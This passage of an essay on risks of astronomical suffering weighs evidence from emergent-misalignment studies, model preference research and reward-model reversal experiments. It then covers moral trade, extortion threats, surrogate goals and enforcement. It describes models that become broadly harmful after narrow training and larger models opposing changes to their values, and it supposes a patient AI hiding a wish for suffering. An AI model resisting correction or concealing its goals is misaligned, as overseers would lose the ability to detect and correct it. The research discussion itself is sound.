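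These ratings do not reliably match behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained versions of one model on six kinds of bad material. They asked each version 350 questions, ten times each, and recorded how many questions drew at least one harmful answer. They also showed each version descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI and asked which it resembled more.

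| Material used for further training | Harmful answer in at least one of ten tries | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Bad financial, medical and sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The version trained on bad security advice gave the most harmful answers and always described itself as aligned. Every version looked less harmful when the researchers counted only one answer per question, so each version's bad behaviour was inconsistent. Weckauff and colleagues conclude that harmful training does not produce a single, coherent malicious character.

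Other work suggests that emergent misalignment is patchy. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares models across eight kinds of bad behaviour and finds that two models with almost the same overall rate can differ greatly in which kinds they show. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a model's internal activity before the harmful training to partly predict how badly it would answer particular questions afterwards. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Earlier work had suggested that a little good training quickly reverses it, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao, Gong and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers.

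Emergent misalignment shows that training can unintentionally make a model broadly malicious, but it is much weaker evidence of a wish for suffering. A model that recommends a dangerous medicine does not follow what happens to the patient, and none of the emergent misalignment experiments gave a model a choice between a victim who suffered and one who died painlessly. A model with a stable wish for suffering would also have to show it in different settings and give something up to satisfy it.

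### Do models' preferences grow with numbers?

If a model did acquire a cruel preference, the harm would depend on whether the preference grew with the number of victims. *Utility Engineering* (2025) estimates how much language models value other outcomes by asking them to choose between pairs. For quantities such as numbers of lives, the value often closely fitted a logarithmic curve, which has no satiation point. Two agents in the four-agent model value cruelty along the same kind of curve.

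The shape of the curve depends on how researchers ask. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how good or bad it would feel to win or lose sums between £0.20 and £12. They described the ratings with a power law, in which strength of feeling is proportional to the sum raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 means twice the money produces twice the feeling, and a lower exponent means feeling grows more slowly than the sum.

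When nine models rated each sum in a separate prompt, the exponents were between 0.01 and 0.37. With an exponent of 0.2, doubling the sum raises the rating by only about 15%. When two of the models rated all the sums together, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, and doubling the sum nearly doubled the rating. Marks and Vollberg treat the ratings as a measure of how a model values outcomes and do not claim that the models feel anything.

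A flat response to single amounts also appeared in a model that had not yet been trained in how to behave, so models may learn it from human writing. Cruelty learned from human writing might then come with some human indifference to large numbers. That indifference would be a weak safeguard, because the same models became almost scope-sensitive when they could compare amounts, and a system choosing between three million victims and three billion could compare them too. But the experiment used sums of money that differed by a factor of only 60, so it is weak evidence of how a model would value suffering.

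Models' stated preferences also vary more with context than a single curve suggests. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while the models wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ranking of outcomes stayed much the same, but the rate at which a model traded one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

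The preferences may not motivate models, either. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, told seven models that their work, which included essays and translations, was part of a competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if they won. Only 51.2% of the time, close to chance, did judges who were unaware of the prize prefer the work done for an outcome the model ranked highly. When the models were urged to do well, judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time.

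Models did worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful. Judges preferred that work to work with no prize attached only 40.5% of the time. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing whether ordinary models want harm, and it suggests that they avoid causing it.

*Utility Engineering* provides similar evidence. Larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power, though some capable models were exceptions. Larger models were also more opposed to changes in their own values. This could make a cruel preference harder to correct if a capable system acquired one, though the paper does not show that models resist such changes in practice. Preferences also became more coherent with size, so these results may not hold for stronger models.

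### A tiny target or a short step

The main objection to all these scenarios is that very few possible minds would want exactly what people abhor, a point Brauner and Grosse-Holz make about future agents in general. Future agents might easily not care about some class of beings that people, after reflection, would want to be free, but they are very unlikely to specifically want those beings to be unfree.

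Geometry supports this intuition if one pictures preferences as directions, with indifference to human values at a right angle to those values. In a space with many dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to any given one. Agreement between two directions can be measured from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions), and for two random directions in 10,000 dimensions it is typically within about 0.01 of zero. If an agent's goals were drawn at random from such a space, strong opposition to human values would be extremely rare.

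An agent could cause astronomical suffering without opposing human values in every respect, which weakens the objection. It could share our taste in music and be indifferent to almost everything else, as long as it had one insatiable wish for others to be in pain. That wish may also be simpler to specify than a wish for good lives. Intense pain is enough to make a life terrible, while many people think a good life needs several things, such as pleasure, friendship and freedom.

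Developers train AI systems on human writing and try to give them human values, rather than choosing goals at random. A system that cares about people's welfare has to represent what hurts them, and a system that wanted to hurt them could use the same knowledge. If a program specifying human values took a million bits, one specifying their exact reverse would take only a few more, because it would be the same program with a minus sign. An unrelated goal of the same complexity would need a million different bits. On this view, a failed attempt to build a benevolent system is more likely to produce a malevolent one than a failed attempt to build a paperclip maximiser is.

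*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) provides the best experimental evidence for this reply. It studied reward models, programs that score answers and are used to train language models. Puri and Prakash took two reward models already trained on 26 million comparisons and trained them on 1,000 more, all from one field, such as medicine, with the harmful advice labelled as better. Before this training, one of the models scored sound advice higher in every test. Afterwards it scored harmful advice higher in 86–97% of tests in seven other fields, including law, careers and home safety, while its score on a standard benchmark fell only from 83.8 to about 79. When the same model was trained to favour polite advice instead, it scored harmful advice higher only about 10% of the time.

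A thousand examples only partly reversed a preference learned from 26 million. On the eight general, open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, the reward model preferred the harmful answer 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training. On a question about ruling the world, where a general preference for harm should be obvious, the figures were 1% and 18%. Language models given the same examples changed less than the reward models did.

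Puri and Prakash's models learned to prefer bad advice, and OpenAI's reversed model learned to produce obscenity. None of these models learned to value suffering, so human values may be easy to reverse only in the direction that training happens to push. The faults were also easy to see, and OpenAI's researchers noticed theirs when they woke up. A reversal would be much more dangerous in a system that could hide it, and a patient system that wanted suffering would have a strong reason to hide it.

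Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, which is a good reason to expect that most systems whose goals go wrong will be indifferent to it. But a system built around human welfare starts close to the goal of causing suffering, so this argument gives little reason to dismiss a reversal of its goal. A reversal would produce an unlimited wish for suffering only if the system represented welfare as a quantity that can fall below zero without limit, and if the error affected that quantity and went unnoticed until the system was powerful. No experiment has produced this combination, and the likelihood of each part is unknown.

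The expected harm would be small only if an agent with both an unlimited wish for suffering and the power to act on it were extremely unlikely. On Newberry's figures, the Solar System could support 10²³ digital lives per century. With a one-in-a-billion chance that such an agent would control all of it, the expected number of victims would still be 10¹⁴ per century, about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

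## Would other aims, and people who oppose cruelty, keep it small?

An agent that wanted unlimited suffering could still use only the resources it controlled. Everyone else would have other uses for theirs, and most would probably hate what the agent was doing. Optimists have four reasons to think cruelty would stay a small share of what a civilisation does: few people want it, careful thought might change the minds of those who do, opponents could pay them to stop, and other powers could stop them by force.

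### How few people want cruelty

Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess that future agents will spend 40 times as much on altruistic aims as on anti-altruistic ones. By anti-altruistic aims they mean those that value what people today would still find bad after careful reflection, which covers most deliberate cruelty. They point out that societies ban hurting people but not helping them, that violence has declined over history, and that most of the suffering people cause today comes from indifference or laziness. They also suggest comparing government budgets, where spending that clearly aims to help others is easier to find than spending that clearly aims to harm them, although they would count part of military spending as harmful in aim.

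This is reasonable evidence about most people in ordinary times. But laws against hurting others have often protected only some people, and the Soviet state paid for the Great Terror out of public funds. When a few leaders control the budget, what most people want is a poor guide to how the state spends it.

The 40-to-1 ratio comes from a calculation of whether humanity's survival would be good for someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Brauner and Grosse-Holz count only the resources that go to altruistic and anti-altruistic aims. They assume that anti-altruists spend a fortieth of this total, or 2.5%, on creating new suffering. They also assume a 20% chance that the universe already contains suffering that people could relieve, in which case altruists would spend 25% of their resources on relieving it. Expected spending on relief is therefore 20% × 25% × 97.5%, or about 4.9% of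 the total. If a unit of resources can relieve as much suffering as it can create, the expected amount of suffering relieved is about twice the amount created.

In a critique of their essay, DiGiovanni accepts the other steps but thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1, which reverses the result.

| Altruistic to anti-altruistic spending | Share spent creating suffering | Expected share spent relieving it |
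|---|---|---|
| 40 to 1 | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 20 to 1 | 5% | 4.8% |
| 10 to 1 | 10% | 4.5% |

Brauner and Grosse-Holz call all the inputs wild guesses, and the result is fragile even if their ratio is right. If the chance that the universe already contains such suffering were 10%, the expected relief would fall to 2.4%, slightly less than the new suffering. They describe their figure for relief as an upper bound, because altruists might run out of suffering to relieve.

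The lower ratio, 10 to 1, doesn't estimate how many sadists there will be, and it is a poor guide to spending on deliberate cruelty because DiGiovanni's main argument concerns suffering as a by-product. DiGiovanni argues that the agents who spread through space will probably favour the spread of life, so many well-meant projects will create suffering. For example, rescuers who found suffering creatures on another planet might help them multiply. The 40-to-1 ratio is more relevant to deliberate cruelty, but it isn't based on any measurement.

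Neither ratio gives the number of victims, which also depends on the size of the civilisation. If 99% of all resources went to aims that were neither altruistic nor anti-altruistic, and the rest were split 40 to 1 between altruistic and anti-altruistic aims, the anti-altruistic aims would still get about one part in 4,000 of everything. The table uses a much smaller share, one part in a million, with Newberry's figures for digital lives.

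| Region settled | Digital lives per century | Victims if cruelty takes a millionth | Share at which victims equal everyone who has ever lived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10¹⁴ | 100 million | a thousandth |
| Solar System | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | a trillionth |
| Milky Way | 10³⁴ | 10²⁸ | one part in 10²³ |

If people settled only the Solar System, cruelty that took a trillionth of its resources would claim at least as many victims each century as the number of people who have ever lived. A millionth would be a minor flaw in the future as a whole, but still a catastrophe without precedent in Earth's past.

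Competition might push the share down further. A ruler who spends resources on tormenting people has less to spend on growth, so rivals who want only to expand might overtake him. Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the same worry about altruists. They cite AI researcher Paul Christiano's reply that competition favours patience more than selfishness, since a patient altruist will gather power first and do good later. Carl Shulman adds that altruists racing to settle space would be just slightly slower than agents who cared only about expansion. Both replies apply equally to patient sadists, so competition is likely to eliminate only the impatient ones.

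### Would reflection change cruel people's minds?

Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect future agents to be better placed to think about morality than people are now, because they should be more intelligent, have more time and know more. They might also have machines that let them experience what another mind experiences. A torturer who had felt his victim's pain might not want to continue. Someone who wanted murderers to suffer forever might, like Sapolsky, come to reject that wish after learning more about why people kill.

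Some firmly held beliefs give way to evidence. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and his colleagues, people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed it with the AI model GPT-4, which answered their particular arguments. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Even strong believers changed their minds somewhat. But these people had agreed to the conversation and could give up the theory without sacrifice, while a persecutor would have to accept that his life's work was a crime.

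Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, once proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and "were more the people we wished we were". Althaus and his co-authors think this would not reform a fanatic, because the person he wishes he were may be more devout, more certain and less merciful. They imagine a theocratic leader who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands of people and gets control of such an AI in 2040. Learning the truth would destroy the meaning of everything he had done, so an AI that cared about his interests might conclude that he would rather have the world changed to fit his beliefs.

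The thought experiment depends on how the AI works out what the fanatic would want. If it first asks what he would value after learning the facts, his wish for vindication might disappear, since he wants the infidels to suffer only because he thinks God condemns them. If it first asks what kind of person he would like to become, the wish would probably survive, because he would choose to become someone no evidence could sway. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that some fanatics might agree to neutral learning if told that, if they are right, more knowledge can only vindicate them.

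Yudkowsky also suggested that terrorists careful enough to build such an AI would be humble enough to let it consider everyone's wishes, not just their own. Althaus and his co-authors reply that a fanatical group could steal the technology. Nazi Germany built rockets and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without either regime becoming more open to doubt.

Reflection may work better on sadists than on fanatics. According to Althaus and his co-authors, many people with callous or sadistic traits know that they have them and wish they did not, while fanatics are more likely to approve of their own hatred. This is an impression, not a measurement. If it is right, the people most likely to reconsider are those whose motive may fade anyway, while fanatics, whose ideology can lead them to see millions of people as enemies, would refuse.

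Many people who are not fanatics also resist evidence. In a 2020 study by the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and his colleagues, about 19% of participants leaned against the idea that people should change their beliefs in response to evidence. In the World Values Survey, 30% of Americans said they would keep their religious beliefs if science contradicted them, and more than 90% of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such conflicts. Few of these people want to hurt anyone, and someone who refuses to doubt that God exists may still be willing to reconsider what the wicked deserve. But the figures suggest that getting everyone to reflect would require the consent of many people who do not want to.

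Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrate a related problem with made-up numbers. Suppose that reducing suffering matters most, and that settling space would then have a value of −10 under good rulers and −100 under indifferent ones. Good rulers would realize this and not settle space, so the value would be zero instead of −10. Indifferent rulers would go ahead, so the value would still be −100. Cruel rulers would presumably be no more willing to stop.

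### Paying people not to be cruel

People who will not change their values may still agree to a bargain. Ord's *Moral Trade* defines a moral trade as an exchange of goods or services between people with different moral views, made so that each thinks the world is better or that their moral duties are better fulfilled. For example, a woman who cares mostly about animals might give money to a poverty charity on condition that a man who cares mostly about poverty stops eating meat.

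*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought, treats bargains like this as the most likely way to reach a future close to the best possible. It compares humanity to a ship looking for a small, distant island. The expedition can succeed even if only some of the crew reach it in small boats, and similarly a minority with good values might bring about much of what matters by trading with everyone else.

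Opponents of cruelty might be able to buy off cruel agents with a small part of their resources. If altruists had 40 times the resources of anti-altruists, as Brauner and Grosse-Holz guess, they could triple the anti-altruists' resources by giving up 5% of their own. Whether a cruel agent accepted the offer would depend on what else it wanted. In the four-agent model, the agent whose other aims never lose value would give up all but one of its 10,000 victims for about 82 units of resources, less than a ten-thousandth of what it has even when poor. The agent that values every victim equally would want the payment, once it was rich, only to spend it on more victims.

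Althaus and his co-authors think most callous or sadistic people resemble the first of those agents, because their desires are selfish and opportunistic. A dictator who enjoys a few thousand deaths a year would probably stop in exchange for a second solar system. There is little direct evidence about this, since nobody has been able to offer a dictator such a trade.

Trade is easiest when two parties' aims differ without being opposed. Brauner and Grosse-Holz give the example of people who want to preserve ecosystems and people who want to end the suffering of wild animals. The two groups disagree about whether to destroy a forest, but an ecosystem whose animals did not suffer would satisfy both. Nothing can satisfy both a man who wants his enemies in agony and people who want nobody in agony. To trade, one side has to give up its aim in return for something else.

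Some people will accept no substitute for what they want. Psychologists call a value sacred when someone will not weigh it against money, comfort or other ordinary goods. In 2007 Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and their colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinian refugees and students about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something they held sacred, such as land or the right of return. Adding money to the deal made those people angrier and more supportive of violence, but they became less opposed if the other side gave up one of its own sacred claims. The results suggest that a fanatic who would take a bribe as an insult might accept a symbolic concession, such as a public confession by his enemies. He might also kill anyone on his own side who compromised. Egyptian militants assassinated President Anwar Sadat in 1981, after he made peace with Israel, and Yigal Amir killed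 Yitzhak Rabin for offering territory to the Palestinians.

Opponents of cruelty may also have sacred values. Many people would think it wrong to reward a torturer even if the payment saved his victims, so a democracy might refuse a bargain that both sides' leaders wanted. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns more generally that majorities might ban valuable trades, and that power might become so concentrated that there was nobody left to trade with.

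Payment also encourages people to become cruel or to pretend that they are. Suppose a federation pays anyone who can show that they would otherwise torment a million minds. If only one person in a thousand really wants to, but everyone else can pass the same test, the bill could grow a thousandfold. MacAskill has raised a worse possibility, in which agents change their own preferences so that they really value suffering and can demand more for giving it up. This would create cruel motives, and if the payments stopped, the recipients would really want to go ahead with the torment.

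Paying an agent not to be cruel reduces suffering if the agent would have been cruel anyway, but it rewards extortion if the agent would have been cruel only to get paid. The buyer has to know which is true. The agent's behaviour before anyone offered to pay is probably the best evidence, but a clever extortionist could stage that behaviour years in advance.

### Threats without a cruel motive

Someone who makes a strategic threat, like a kidnapper, need not want anyone to suffer. An agent indifferent to suffering, such as a machine that wanted only more paperclips, might threaten to create and torment a trillion minds unless altruists handed over a star. The limits on cruel motives would not apply to it, because it would have no appetite for cruelty that could fade and no enemy it could finish punishing.

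The number of victims a threatener would choose depends on how much the target cares about that number. Suppose one unit of resources can torment 1,000 minds, and an altruist would give up ten units to spare them. A threatener who always carried out refused threats would risk one unit to gain ten, and so would come out ahead on average if the altruist gave in more than one time in eleven. If the altruist cared about victims in proportion to their number, threatening a billion minds would be worth a million times as much to the threatener as threatening a thousand. A target who felt much the same about a thousand victims as about a billion would give the threatener no reason to choose the larger number. Threateners would therefore gain most from threatening astronomical suffering when their targets are the people who care most about it.

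Most threats need not lead to any suffering. If targets always gave in, threateners would get what they demanded without tormenting anyone, and if everyone knew that targets never gave in, threats would be pointless. Suffering is most likely when the two sides misjudge each other. If agents made a thousand threats, each against a trillion minds, and carried out only 1% of them, 10 trillion minds would suffer.

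Forethought is less hopeful than Brauner and Grosse-Holz that few resources will go into threats. It argues that threats might be hard to prevent and that carrying them out could make the future "worse than nothing". Almost everyone would be better off in a world without threats, but each agent may still do better by making them. Countries have fought many wars that left both sides worse off than a settlement would have. Threats will therefore stay rare only if some institution or habit keeps agents from gaining by them.

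One possible defense is a firm policy of never giving in to threats, which works if potential threateners learn of it before they commit themselves. But if both sides can make irreversible commitments, each has a reason to commit first, and two agents who commit at about the same time may bind themselves to an outcome neither wants. Fanatics are especially dangerous here because, as Althaus and his co-authors note, people readily believe a fanatic's threats to kill them but doubt his promises to help, which makes his threats effective and a settlement with him hard to reach.

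Baumann has proposed giving AI systems surrogate goals, which would make threats less harmful when agents carry them out but would not stop the threats. Suppose an altruistic AI cared as much about preventing the manufacture of a certain worthless metal sphere as about preventing a particular amount of torment. An extortionist could then threaten to make spheres. If the AI refused and the extortionist carried out the threat, there would be some useless spheres and no additional suffering.

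For a surrogate goal to work, extortionists must believe the AI cares about the spheres, and making spheres must not take more resources than tormenting minds. The AI must also respond to threats to make spheres in the same way as threats to torment minds. If it gave in less often to threats to make spheres, extortionists would go back to threatening minds. If it gave in more often, it would be easier to exploit than before. A surrogate goal would also do nothing against a sadist or a fanatic, who wants the suffering as well as the payment.

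### Stopping cruelty by force

Reflection and trade are likely to fail with the same people. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing with a given ruler, and the chances were independent, both would fail with one ruler in a hundred. But a ruler who considers doubt a sin usually considers compromise a betrayal too, so both could fail with close to one ruler in ten, leaving force as the only way to restrain those rulers.

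Althaus and his co-authors give good reasons to expect fanatics to be weak. They counted only three countries under clearly fanatical governments when they wrote: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. These had about 2% of the world's people and 0.5% of its economic output, while liberal democracies had roughly three quarters of the world's output. Fanatics also make many enemies, since communists, religious extremists and extreme nationalists tend to hate one another as well as everyone else. They make mistakes because they reject evidence. ISIS wasted resources defending Dabiq because of a prophecy, and Nazi Germany drove out many of the scientists who could have helped it build an atomic bomb.

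These disadvantages take time to have an effect, and a fanatical group might seize power first. Lenin, Mao and Iran's clerics all took power by revolution. Fanatics are often willing to die for their cause and have fewer scruples about terror. Some have also let weapons engineers work without ideological interference, and others could steal what they failed to invent. Althaus and his co-authors still think fanaticism is more likely to die out than to dominate the world, which seems a fair reading of this evidence. They worry more that it might survive without dominating.

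Even a weak regime can survive if its neighbours cannot or will not remove it. According to Althaus and his co-authors, popular protest has never overthrown any of the most totalitarian and fanatical regimes. Stalin and Mao held power until they died, and foreign armies overthrew the Nazi and Khmer Rouge regimes. The Cambodian case gives little reason to expect other countries to rescue victims. Vietnam invaded in December 1978 mainly because the Khmer Rouge had been attacking Vietnamese territory. Many governments condemned the invasion, and representatives of the fallen regime kept Cambodia's seat at the United Nations for years afterwards.

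North Korea's economy is worth about $30 billion, but it can deter much richer countries. Its nuclear weapons could do so much damage that nobody tries to end its abuses by force. Governments also respect a general rule against interfering in one another's affairs, which usually prevents wars but also protects governments that torture their own people.

### A small share that lasts

Technology might make defence even easier, and space would help the defender because an attacker would have to cross enormous distances. If defence is easier than attack, a cruel regime could not conquer its neighbours, which would limit its size. But the neighbours could not remove the regime either, and its victims would still be unprotected. A regime does not have to conquer anyone to get victims if it runs digital minds on its own computers.

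Such a regime could last indefinitely. Ordinary dictatorships often weaken when the dictator dies, but a ruler who could extend his life or copy his mind onto a computer might never leave office, and AI could watch every subject for signs of rebellion. The world might not stay divided, because a single power with much better AI might take control of everything. In January 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 74% chance that several powers would still share the world after AI had transformed it.

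Suppose fanatics held 1% of the Milky Way and everyone else held the rest. By ordinary measures, the fanatics would have lost. But on Newberry's figures, their territory could support 10³² digital lives per century. If they used a millionth of it for cruelty, or one part in a hundred million of the galaxy's resources, they would have 10²⁶ victims per century, a thousand trillion times the number of people who have ever lived.

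Distance would delay any rescue. News of atrocities 10,000 light years away would take 10,000 years to arrive, and a fleet would need at least as long to get there. If the regime tormented a trillion minds at normal speed for those 20,000 years, the minds would together experience 20 quadrillion years of suffering, or about 200,000 years for every person who has ever lived. At 20 watts each, they would use about as much power as humanity does today.

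Opponents of cruelty therefore have the most influence before people settle other stars. In 2018 MacAskill described a possible way of dividing the universe, in which each of ten billion people would receive an equal part, perhaps a thousand galaxies, and could then trade. One advantage is that nobody would control everything. But if one person in a million wanted to use their part for torment and would not sell it, 10,000 people would have 10 million galaxies between them. Althaus and his co-authors believe that MacAskill has since become more pessimistic about such schemes. If everyone instead voted on what happens everywhere, the majority would outvote those 10,000 people, but it could also forbid harmless things.

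Althaus and his co-authors propose a compromise between these systems, a founding law for all settlements that would forbid inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any being. People could otherwise live as they liked. Most people who do not want to torment anyone would lose nothing by agreeing, and a sadist who expected to be weak might also agree, since he could become someone else's victim.

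Enforcing the law would be harder than agreeing on it. A digital prison would give off the same heat as any other computer of its size, so an observer with a telescope could not tell whether the trillion minds inside it were in agony or happy. Inspectors would need access to the programs and would have to be there already when something went wrong. Settlers would probably have to accept inspection before they left, while the people who wanted it could still refuse to let them go.
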